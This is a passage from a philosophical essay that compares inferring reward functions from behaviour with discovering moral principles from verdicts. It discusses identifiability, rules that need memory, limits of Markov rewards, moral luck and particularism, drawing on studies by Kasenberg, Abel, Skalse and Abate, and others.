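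The threshold determines what counts as a rule. Shah and colleagues warn that if it is too low, the method will classify a tile as forbidden when people merely disliked it. This is the confusion between Ruth and Gwen, and the method resolves it with a threshold that the researcher sets in advance. MOCI also gave both types a negative weight on water. But once the water is off limits, its weight doesn't affect any prediction, so the routes provide no evidence for that weight over any other.

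Shah and colleagues checked one rival explanation, a model in which everybody has the same preferences. Over 50 runs, the correct model with two types fitted better by about 0.03 in log-likelihood per route. They call the improvement systematic, and over 50 runs it may be, but one record of twenty routes would be only about twice as probable under the two-type model as under the single-type model. They didn't test a model in which water carries a very large penalty and nothing is forbidden.

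The water in this experiment was also a physical barrier, so staying out of it was not a refusal to enter. Similarly, someone who has never robbed a church may be obeying a rule, or may never have had the chance or the wish. Her behavior would look the same in all three cases, like the avoidance of the water tiles.

### What a value means and how much it counts

Other researchers start from a list of named values and ask how a person balances them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) divide this into two problems. The first is what a value such as sustainability means in a particular setting, which they call its grounding, and the second is how much weight each person gives it.

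In their introductory example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly longer one on the motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway although it is worse on efficiency, the value that matters more to her. Her weights depend on the units, since measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them without changing any choice.

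To learn the groundings, they first collect pairs of courses of events and, for each value, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much better one course serves that value than the other. The numbers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but here they measure strength of preference and don't reflect mistakes. A neural network then learns a reward for each value that reproduces the numbers. As with other linked comparisons, this fixes the total rewards up to a constant.

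The second stage infers the weights from conduct:

1. Start with arbitrary weights and add up the value rewards accordingly.
2. Compute how an agent with the combined reward would behave, using a maximum-entropy model.
3. Compare how often this agent takes each action in each state with how often the observed agent does.
4. Shift the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

They tested both stages on simulated agents. In one test, which has 1,200 states, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against proximity, which means saving people whatever the risk. The learned groundings correctly ranked more than 98% of randomly chosen pairs of courses of events, and the recovered weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

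In the other test, drivers cross a part of the Shanghai road network with 714 segments and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The recovered weights led to the same routes as the true weights, apart from ties, but some of the recovered weights were wrong.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
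| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that the method can't guarantee recovering the original weights here. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so shifting weight between efficiency and sustainability can leave the route unchanged. Randomness in the choices probably matters too, since the firefighters chose noisily while the drivers always took a best route.

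The wrong weights would matter if speed and fuel use were no longer correlated. The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability. If she had to choose between two equally comfortable roads, one of which saved four units of fuel for each extra unit of time, she would take the faster road, but a program using the weights recovered for her would choose the one that saves fuel.

The tests also favored the method in some ways. The program had the agents' exact policies rather than a sample of their journeys, and the agents did add up weighted values, as the method assumes. The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. Rules enter the model only through what happens when someone catches the offender. The model can therefore represent a woman who keeps promises because she would lose people's trust by breaking them, but it would need another value, such as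 fidelity, to explain why she keeps a promise that she could break in secret.

With real people there are no true weights to compare with, so a researcher has to look for rival weights by checking how far each weight can move before the predicted choices change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention their own work fitting a similar model to real preferences in one-off decisions. They also cite a study that used people's answers to score acts on four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). These principles seem likely to pose the same problem as fuel and speed, because a treatment that helps a patient is often also the one the patient would choose. A researcher could then learn little from a doctor's record about how the doctor weighs beneficence against autonomy.

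### Rules that need a memory

A more basic objection is that some rule-following behavior fits no reward on the states the observer has chosen. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives an abstract three-state example with the same structure as a rule that you and a friend should take turns paying for coffee. Suppose the states are "friend has just paid", "you have just paid" and "the bill has arrived". When the bill arrives, the state doesn't record who paid last, which determines whose turn it is.

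For any reward on the transitions between these states, some optimal policy always does the same thing when the bill arrives. Someone who always pays breaks the turn-taking rule at every meeting after the first. The best anyone can do without memory is toss a coin, which still breaks the rule half the time. A reward that made paying and not paying equally good would permit taking turns, but it would also permit never paying.

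In a more familiar case, Kasenberg (2017) points out in *AI Ethics* that whether you must pay rent depends on whether you have already paid it this month.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the objection on a simulated care robot. The robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1, and the state records only the signals at that step and whether the robot has just given care. On most steps there is no signal, so a patient who has consented looks the same as one who has refused. Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials, each applying Ng and Russell's method to 30 demonstrations of correct conduct, each 30 steps long. In every trial, the robot that used the inferred reward did the wrong thing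 on 30% to 70% of steps.

Arnold and colleagues raise other objections that better states wouldn't answer. They argue that judging an act morally involves the agent's intentions, her reasons, and what she would have done otherwise. One person helps someone in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding his hand, and both may be following the same norm. They also describe a shop where a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer, and a thief who is caught loses 100. Stealing is then better for the customer than buying if the chance of being caught is below about 30%, and a program that learns from customers who act on this will learn to steal. Kasenberg grants that this last problem affects any method that learns from conduct.

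Their alternative is to write norms in a logical language and treat them as constraints. The agent finds the acts that best satisfy the norms, then picks the one with the most reward. People can read and correct these norms, and teach new ones in words. The language can express order in time, so the consent rule becomes "after consent, give care at every step until the patient withdraws it", together with its reverse.

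Kasenberg and colleagues describe a program that infers norms from conduct by searching for short logical formulas that the demonstrator obeys much better than random behaviour would. They measure a violation by how many steps must be deleted from the record for the rest to obey the formula, with later steps counting less. To check a formula, the program builds a small state machine that stores only as much of the past as the formula requires.

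The observer could add the missing fact to the state. If the care robot's state recorded whether the patient currently consents, a simple reward would produce the right conduct. The state "promise due" already works this way. But Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who knew which facts to include would already nearly know the norm. Including the whole past doesn't help either, because no state would ever occur twice and the program could not generalise from one to another.

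They concede, though, that a method that learned the reward and the necessary memory together could in principle overcome the problem. That seems to me the best reply, and it narrows the objection considerably. The objection still counts against rewards defined on a list of states that was fixed too early, but it leaves open whether some moral views can't be captured by any reward. Norm inference also needs help, because someone has to tell the program that consent is a signal to track. The care experiment tested only the reward method. Kasenberg and colleagues say that their own search could in principle find the consent rule but would take a long time, because the formula is complicated.

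Inferring norms also leaves the problem of rival explanations. The search trades off brevity against fit, so it can return several norms for the same conduct, and the record gives no basis for choosing between them. Kasenberg and colleagues also ran the search on demonstrators who followed no norm and moved around a 4 by 4 grid collecting randomly chosen rewards. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that obeyed an inferred norm earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They count this in favour of the method, since it predicts well even when its assumption is false. The result also means that an observer who finds a norm that fits a person's conduct has little reason to believe that she follows it.

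## Where rewards and moral principles differ

The comparison between inferring a reward and finding a moral principle rests on four matches.

| Inferring a reward | Finding a moral principle |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Moral principle |
| Conduct | Verdicts |
| Environment | Case |
| Behavioural model | Theory of error |

Of the four parallels, the one between an agent's conduct and a moral theory's verdicts is the closest. Dietrich and List record a theory's verdicts with a function that has the same form as a choice function in decision theory, but it gives the options an agent may choose instead of the ones she does choose. Any theorem about which choice functions fit a ranking of options therefore also holds for verdicts. Environments and cases are less alike, because an environment can contain many connected choices, while philosophers usually describe a case with only one. The other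 two parallels fail in more important ways.

### Differences of notation and differences of view

Some rewards that predict the same choices differ only in their units, like dollars and cents, whereas moral theories that give the same verdicts may contradict each other. Changes to a reward that preserve its ranking of policies vary in how much they obscure about the original reward.

| Change to the reward | Moral counterpart | Is there a real disagreement? |
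|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | The unit of wrongness | Only when someone weighs one theory against another |
| Add a constant | The zero point | Only when choices affect how many lives there are |
| Potential shaping | Whether a reason lies in the past or the future | Disputed |
| Next-state redistribution | Whether results matter beyond the risk taken | Yes, about blame |

The unit makes no difference within a single theory, but it matters to someone who divides her confidence between two theories, like the woman deciding about the statue.

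Adding a constant to the reward at every step affects no choice, provided that the steps after the episode ends are included. Adding a positive constant only to the earlier steps gives an agent that can prolong the episode a reason to do so. Something similar happens to a utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total welfare. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life she rates at 1, so that having the child improves the world. If she lowers her rating of every life by 2, the child's life counts as −1 and having the child makes the world worse. The change doesn't affect choices between outcomes in which the same people exist.

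Two rewards that differ only by shaping can correspond to moral principles that disagree. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann discusses Chappell's view that virtue ethicists, unlike consequentialists, accept that some reasons do not come from the future. The woman's reason to keep her word seems to be one of these, because it comes from what she said last month. But if the states record whether she kept her word, shaping can move the reward for keeping it into the future without changing any choice, so Dreier would see only a difference in notation. Yet a consequentialist who thinks the promise binds her only because of what will follow and a virtue ethicist who thinks it binds her because she made it can't both be right.

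Redistribution also hides the disagreement about moral luck. Two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child. Some philosophers think both did the same wrong because they took the same risk, while others think the one who killed did something much worse. Suppose the first group counts 10,000 times the chance of a death against every drunk drive, and the second counts 10,000 against a drive that kills and nothing against one that doesn't. If the chance of a death is one in a thousand, both groups count an average of 10 against driving. On an emptier road, where the chance is one in ten thousand, both count an average of 1. The two groups give the same advice about every journey on every road, but they still disagree about how much to blame the driver who got home safely. Asking people which of the two journeys was worse would reveal this disagreement, but watching them decide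 whether to drive would not.

Parfit's three theories differ in a way that none of these changes describes. If he is right that they share their principles, all three could assign the same number to every step and still disagree about why those numbers are correct. An observer who recovered the reward exactly would still have to choose between the theories, so in this respect the comparison with rewards understates the problem in ethics.

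### Judgments about reasons

Moral philosophers also have evidence that conduct doesn't provide, because they can ask why an act is wrong, or whether a general principle seems true. In *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, a chapter of his book, Baumann proposes that intuitions and considered judgments can serve as evidence, as long as they concern particular cases. He treats people's intuitions about general principles as a complication for the analogy with science.

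This complication is serious because judgments about reasons can count against a theory whose verdicts are all correct. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Almost everyone agrees that he may save her. But Williams thought that if the man saves her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has "one thought too many." Anyone who shares this reaction has evidence against some explanations of the verdict, though the verdict itself is not in doubt.

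The theorems don't rule out asking the woman why she kept her promise. But her answer would describe her motives, and people often credit themselves with better motives than they had. The philosopher is asking what makes the act right, and someone can answer that well while being wrong about her own motives.

Judgments about moral principles help least where philosophers need them most. If people find it obvious that promises matter for more than trust, that favours the fidelity theory over the trust theory, but the case of the promise to the dying man already separates those two. Judgments about principles such as "keep your promises" don't help to choose between Parfit's three theories, because all three include those principles. Only a judgment about the deepest level would help, such as that breaking a promise is wrong *because* somebody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed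 it. Few people have a firm view about that, and the philosophers who have one disagree.

Baumann's other complication is that observations can depend on theories. An astronomer who reports a planet's position relies on a theory of how her telescope bends light. In ethics, suppose a woman says "I'll be there on Saturday" and then stays at home. One judge calls this a broken promise and another a change of plan, and both must decide what counts as a promise before they can apply a principle about promises. Someone inferring rewards from conduct faces the same difficulty when choosing which states and actions to include in the model.

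But a moral judge can also change her verdicts because of the theory she is testing. A philosopher who has defended the trust theory for twenty years may find that secret betrayals no longer strike her as wrong. Her verdicts then support the theory partly because she holds it. In contrast, an observer's hypothesis about the woman with the promise doesn't cause her to break her word. Collecting verdicts from people who hold no theory would reduce the problem, but it would ignore those who have thought longest about the cases.

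### Patterns, priorities and possibilities

There are also moral views that no reward on single steps can reproduce. Suppose a father drives his children, Leo and Mia, to school and back, and both want the front seat. He thinks each should have it once a day, in either order, so two rules are acceptable, "Leo in the morning, Mia in the afternoon" and the reverse. Unlike the rule about taking turns to pay for coffee, neither requires him to remember anything.

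Let $L_1$ and $M_1$ be the rewards for seating Leo or Mia in front in the morning, and $L_2$ and $M_2$ the rewards in the afternoon, after discounting. Whatever these numbers are,

$$(L_1+M_2)+(M_1+L_2)=(L_1+L_2)+(M_1+M_2).$$

The left side adds the totals of the two fair rules, and the right side adds those of the two unfair ones, which seat the same child in front both times. If both fair rules were better than both unfair rules, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are equal. If the fair rules tie for best, the unfair ones must tie with them. So no reward makes only the fair rules best. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the abstract version, a task of choosing each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

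They also consider a looser standard, which requires each acceptable rule to score higher than every unacceptable one but lets the acceptable rules score differently from each other. The father's rule fails that too, as the equation shows. A milder rule, which forbids only seating Leo in front twice, passes. If Mia's turns are worth 1 and Leo's are worth 0, seating Leo in front twice scores 0 and the three alternatives score at least 1. But an agent who maximises this reward will always seat Mia in front, so it avoids favouring Leo by favouring Mia instead.

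To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that fitted them, and the share of sets with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not moral rules, so the exact shares are weak evidence about ethics. But fairness between people tends to make very different patterns equally acceptable, since it allows any arrangement in which everyone gets a turn.

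A reward can always make a single chosen rule the best one, by giving 1 for following it and 0 for anything else. But a reward can fail to capture a moral view that accepts several different patterns, or that ranks the options below the best one. An observer who fits a reward anyway may not notice. Suppose a father drives his two children to school and back, tosses a coin each morning to decide who sits in front, and gives the other child the front seat in the afternoon. Each child sits in front half the time on both journeys, so the observer concludes that the father doesn't care who sits where, and predicts that the same child will sit in front both times on half of all days. This never happens, and the observer would discover the mistake by looking at whole days instead of single journeys.

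*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes results like these as restrictions on rewards defined over the same states that describe the environment. If the afternoon state also records who sat in front that morning, a reward of 1 for seating the other child is enough. Another solution is to use more than one reward. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. For instance, one reward could count Leo's turns and another Mia's, and a rule would be acceptable when neither count is zero.

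Keeping several rewards separate matters because combining them restricts how they can trade off. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if it is a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore can't rank policies by how well the worst-off person does. If Leo gets two turns and Mia gets none, or the reverse, the worst-off child gets none, whereas if each gets one turn, the worst-off child gets one. But under any weights, the even split's score is the average of the scores of the two uneven splits, so it can't be higher than both.

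A weighted sum of rewards also cannot represent absolute priority. Suppose a woman puts promises first and considers charity only when comparing policies that keep promises equally often. She must rank always keeping her promises and never giving above keeping 99.95% of them and always giving. With a weight of 1,000 on promises and 1 on charity, the first policy scores 1,000 and the second scores 999.5 + 1 = 1,000.5, so the sum reverses her ranking. With any larger weight, the same reversal occurs for a policy that breaks fewer promises. The sum still agrees with her that the best policy is to always keep promises and always give.

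Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if each person and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. He took this as support for utilitarianism. An observer who fits one reward to a person with several values therefore makes the substantial moral assumption, before looking at any evidence, that the person balances those values much as a utilitarian balances people's interests.

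The same goes for caution. An official who prefers saving five lives for certain to an even chance of saving eleven or none gives up half a life on average. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the number of lives saved, so that each extra life adds a little less value. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward on single steps can reproduce the effect of this function if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the reward has to rank every conceivable history correctly. Such a reward can sometimes be constructed for a particular environment where events never repeat, but it would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

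Other moral concerns are about what could have happened. John Locke described a man who gladly stays in a room, talking to someone he has longed to see, without knowing that the door is locked. Whoever locked it took away his ability to leave, even though he would have stayed anyway. Skalse and Abate call requirements of this kind modal, such as an instruction to always remain *able* to return to the start. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can reproduce such an instruction by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward can do so in every environment, unless the requirement doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, a locked door doesn't confine someone who can leave through a window, so the list of penalised states has to change from house to house, even though the principle "don't take away people's ability to leave" stays the same.

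The identifiability theorems cover only the rewards that fit the evidence. If someone's real view is about fair shares, priority or freedom to leave, it may not be expressible as a reward, and the evidence then has more possible explanations than the theorems cover.

### Dilemmas, heroism and particular cases

Dietrich and List's function can also leave an agent with no permissible option, which they call a moral dilemma. For example, a woman who has promised the same Saturday to two friends might do wrong whatever she does. Maximising a reward can't produce this result when the agent has finitely many actions, because at least one action always has the highest value and is therefore permitted.

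Heroism causes the opposite difficulty. Most people think giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable but not required. If permissible acts are the ones with the highest value, giving the kidney can't be both better and optional. Assigning both options equal value makes giving optional, but then it is no better than not giving. Dietrich and List set this complication aside, though they sketch a way to handle it with a second function that picks out what a saint or hero would choose.

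There may also be no principle to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. An absolute principle against breaking promises means that every act of breaking one is wrong overall, while a contributory principle means that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though something else may count for more. According to the encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, W. D. Ross accepted general contributory duties but didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. A reward that adds up weighted features has the form of Ross's duties.

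Particularists reject even those, since they think the same feature can count for one act and against another. Illegality is usually a reason not to do something, but for someone protesting an unjust law it can be a reason to do it. A reward function can represent this because it can give each combination of features its own number. Finding a reward that fits someone's behavior therefore doesn't show that they follow a principle, since some reward would fit even the conduct of a perfect particularist who follows none.

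### Values that depend on other values

People value some things because they value others, and de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that utility functions lose this information. His example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A utility function can represent how much she prefers vaccination to the alternative, but not why she prefers it. An algorithm that sees her get the injection might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then have no reason to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

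He proposes to compute the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. Then the vaccine has an impact of 0.15 × 100 = 15, and if it is worth nothing in itself, that is its whole value. If she were already immune, its value would be zero.

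The objection is strong against a bare ranking of outcomes but weaker against the models in inverse reinforcement learning, which represent rewards and transition probabilities separately. The outcome reward already represents a woman who keeps promises because of the trust that follows. De Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for representing such relations. But an observer of a single situation lacks evidence for this description over the act reward.

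Because values depend on one another, people can infer some of them from others without seeing them in action. Someone who has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin can still be confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, since scorpions threaten things that nearly everybody wants. Similarly, an observer who knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu can predict how she would feel about a new medicine. A moral theory that derives its principles from something deeper can likewise cover acts that nobody has yet judged.

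The relations in his model are causal, though, and moral explanations often aren't. If someone keeps a promise to a friend because doing so respects him, keeping it is part of what respecting him consists in. It doesn't *cause* respect in the way that a vaccine prevents flu. Conduct can still reveal such a relation when one thing can occur without the other. If the friend tells her not to bother, keeping the promise no longer shows him any respect, and a woman who cared about keeping it only for that reason would stop. Conduct fails to reveal the relation only when the two things always occur together, and if Parfit is right, his three explanations of wrongness always apply to the same acts.

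### From what someone values to what is right

De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts, and the reward functions in the theorems are, in effect, facts of the same kind. If every condition of the theorems held and an observer recovered a person's reward exactly, the observer would have learned a fact about that person. A slave owner who consistently did what he valued would have a reward function as definite as anyone else's, but learning it would give nobody a reason to act on it.

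Applying the theorems to a judge's verdicts has the same limit. Perfect evidence and a perfect method would reveal only the principle she follows in judging, which might be a bad one. The behavioural model and the theory of error differ on this point. In inverse reinforcement learning, a mistake is a failure to do what one's own values recommend, whereas in ethics a judge can apply her principles faultlessly and still be wrong.

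Some philosophers think there is no standard beyond what a person would accept after full reflection. On their view, the gap between rewards and moral principles is smaller, because recovering a person's values and correcting her mistakes by her own standards would come close to finding out what is right for her. But some gap remains even then. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and asks whether an artificial assistant should help him. His present value and the one he would have if he knew the truth are both facts about him, so we can't tell from psychology alone which of them the assistant should serve.

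For a moral realist, this further step from what the judge values to what is right adds uncertainty, because two people can agree completely about what she values and still disagree about whether she is right. It also reduces uncertainty, because a philosopher may discard a verdict that is mistaken, whereas an observer who wants to know what the woman values should not discard a choice merely because it was bad.

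### Whether ethics is worse off

If rival theories disagree about some describable case, as the trust theory and the fidelity theory do, a moral philosopher is better placed to tell them apart than someone who watches conduct. Next-state redistribution can hide differences in how theories value steps that never happen. An observer might never see a kept promise destroy trust, but a philosopher can ask about that case without waiting for it to happen.

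A moral principle is also more constrained than a reward function. The reward function for the promise example can be any list of numbers. A philosopher has to apply the same principle to similar cases, which rules out most of the rivals in the worst-case theorems, such as the one in which the woman secretly loses 1,000 whenever a kept promise goes unnoticed. But this restriction is only as strong as the agreement about which cases are similar. Consequentialisers, for example, treat my broken promise and yours as different outcomes.

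Moral theories that agree about every case are harder to tell apart than equivalent rewards, because observing behaviour in a second environment can often distinguish the rewards. Skalse and Abate can also describe every reward that fits a given policy, so an observer can check which conclusions hold under all of them. Nobody has a comparable description of all the moral theories that fit a given set of verdicts. Consequentialising produces some of them, and Parfit's long argument produced only three. If Baumann is right that one credible rival is enough to undermine belief in a theory's explanations, not knowing which other theories fit the same verdicts is itself a reason to doubt those explanations.

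Choosing the wrong moral theory does much less practical harm than choosing the wrong reward, though. A program with the wrong reward may break a promise as soon as a friend becomes forgetful. If Parfit is right that his three theories agree, someone who accepts the wrong one will never act wrongly as a result. Dietrich and List argue that anyone who thinks reasons matter should still reject the view that little is at stake in this choice. They compare that view to instrumentalism in science, which treats theories only as useful devices for accommodating observations.

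The Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist theories can still agree in their verdicts about what the woman should say if a child asks why it was wrong to break the promise, even though they imply different true answers. She ought to be honest, which requires her to say what she believes, and she can be honest and mistaken. If she is a sincere Kantian, all three theories can therefore imply that she should give the Kantian answer, although two of them imply that it is false.
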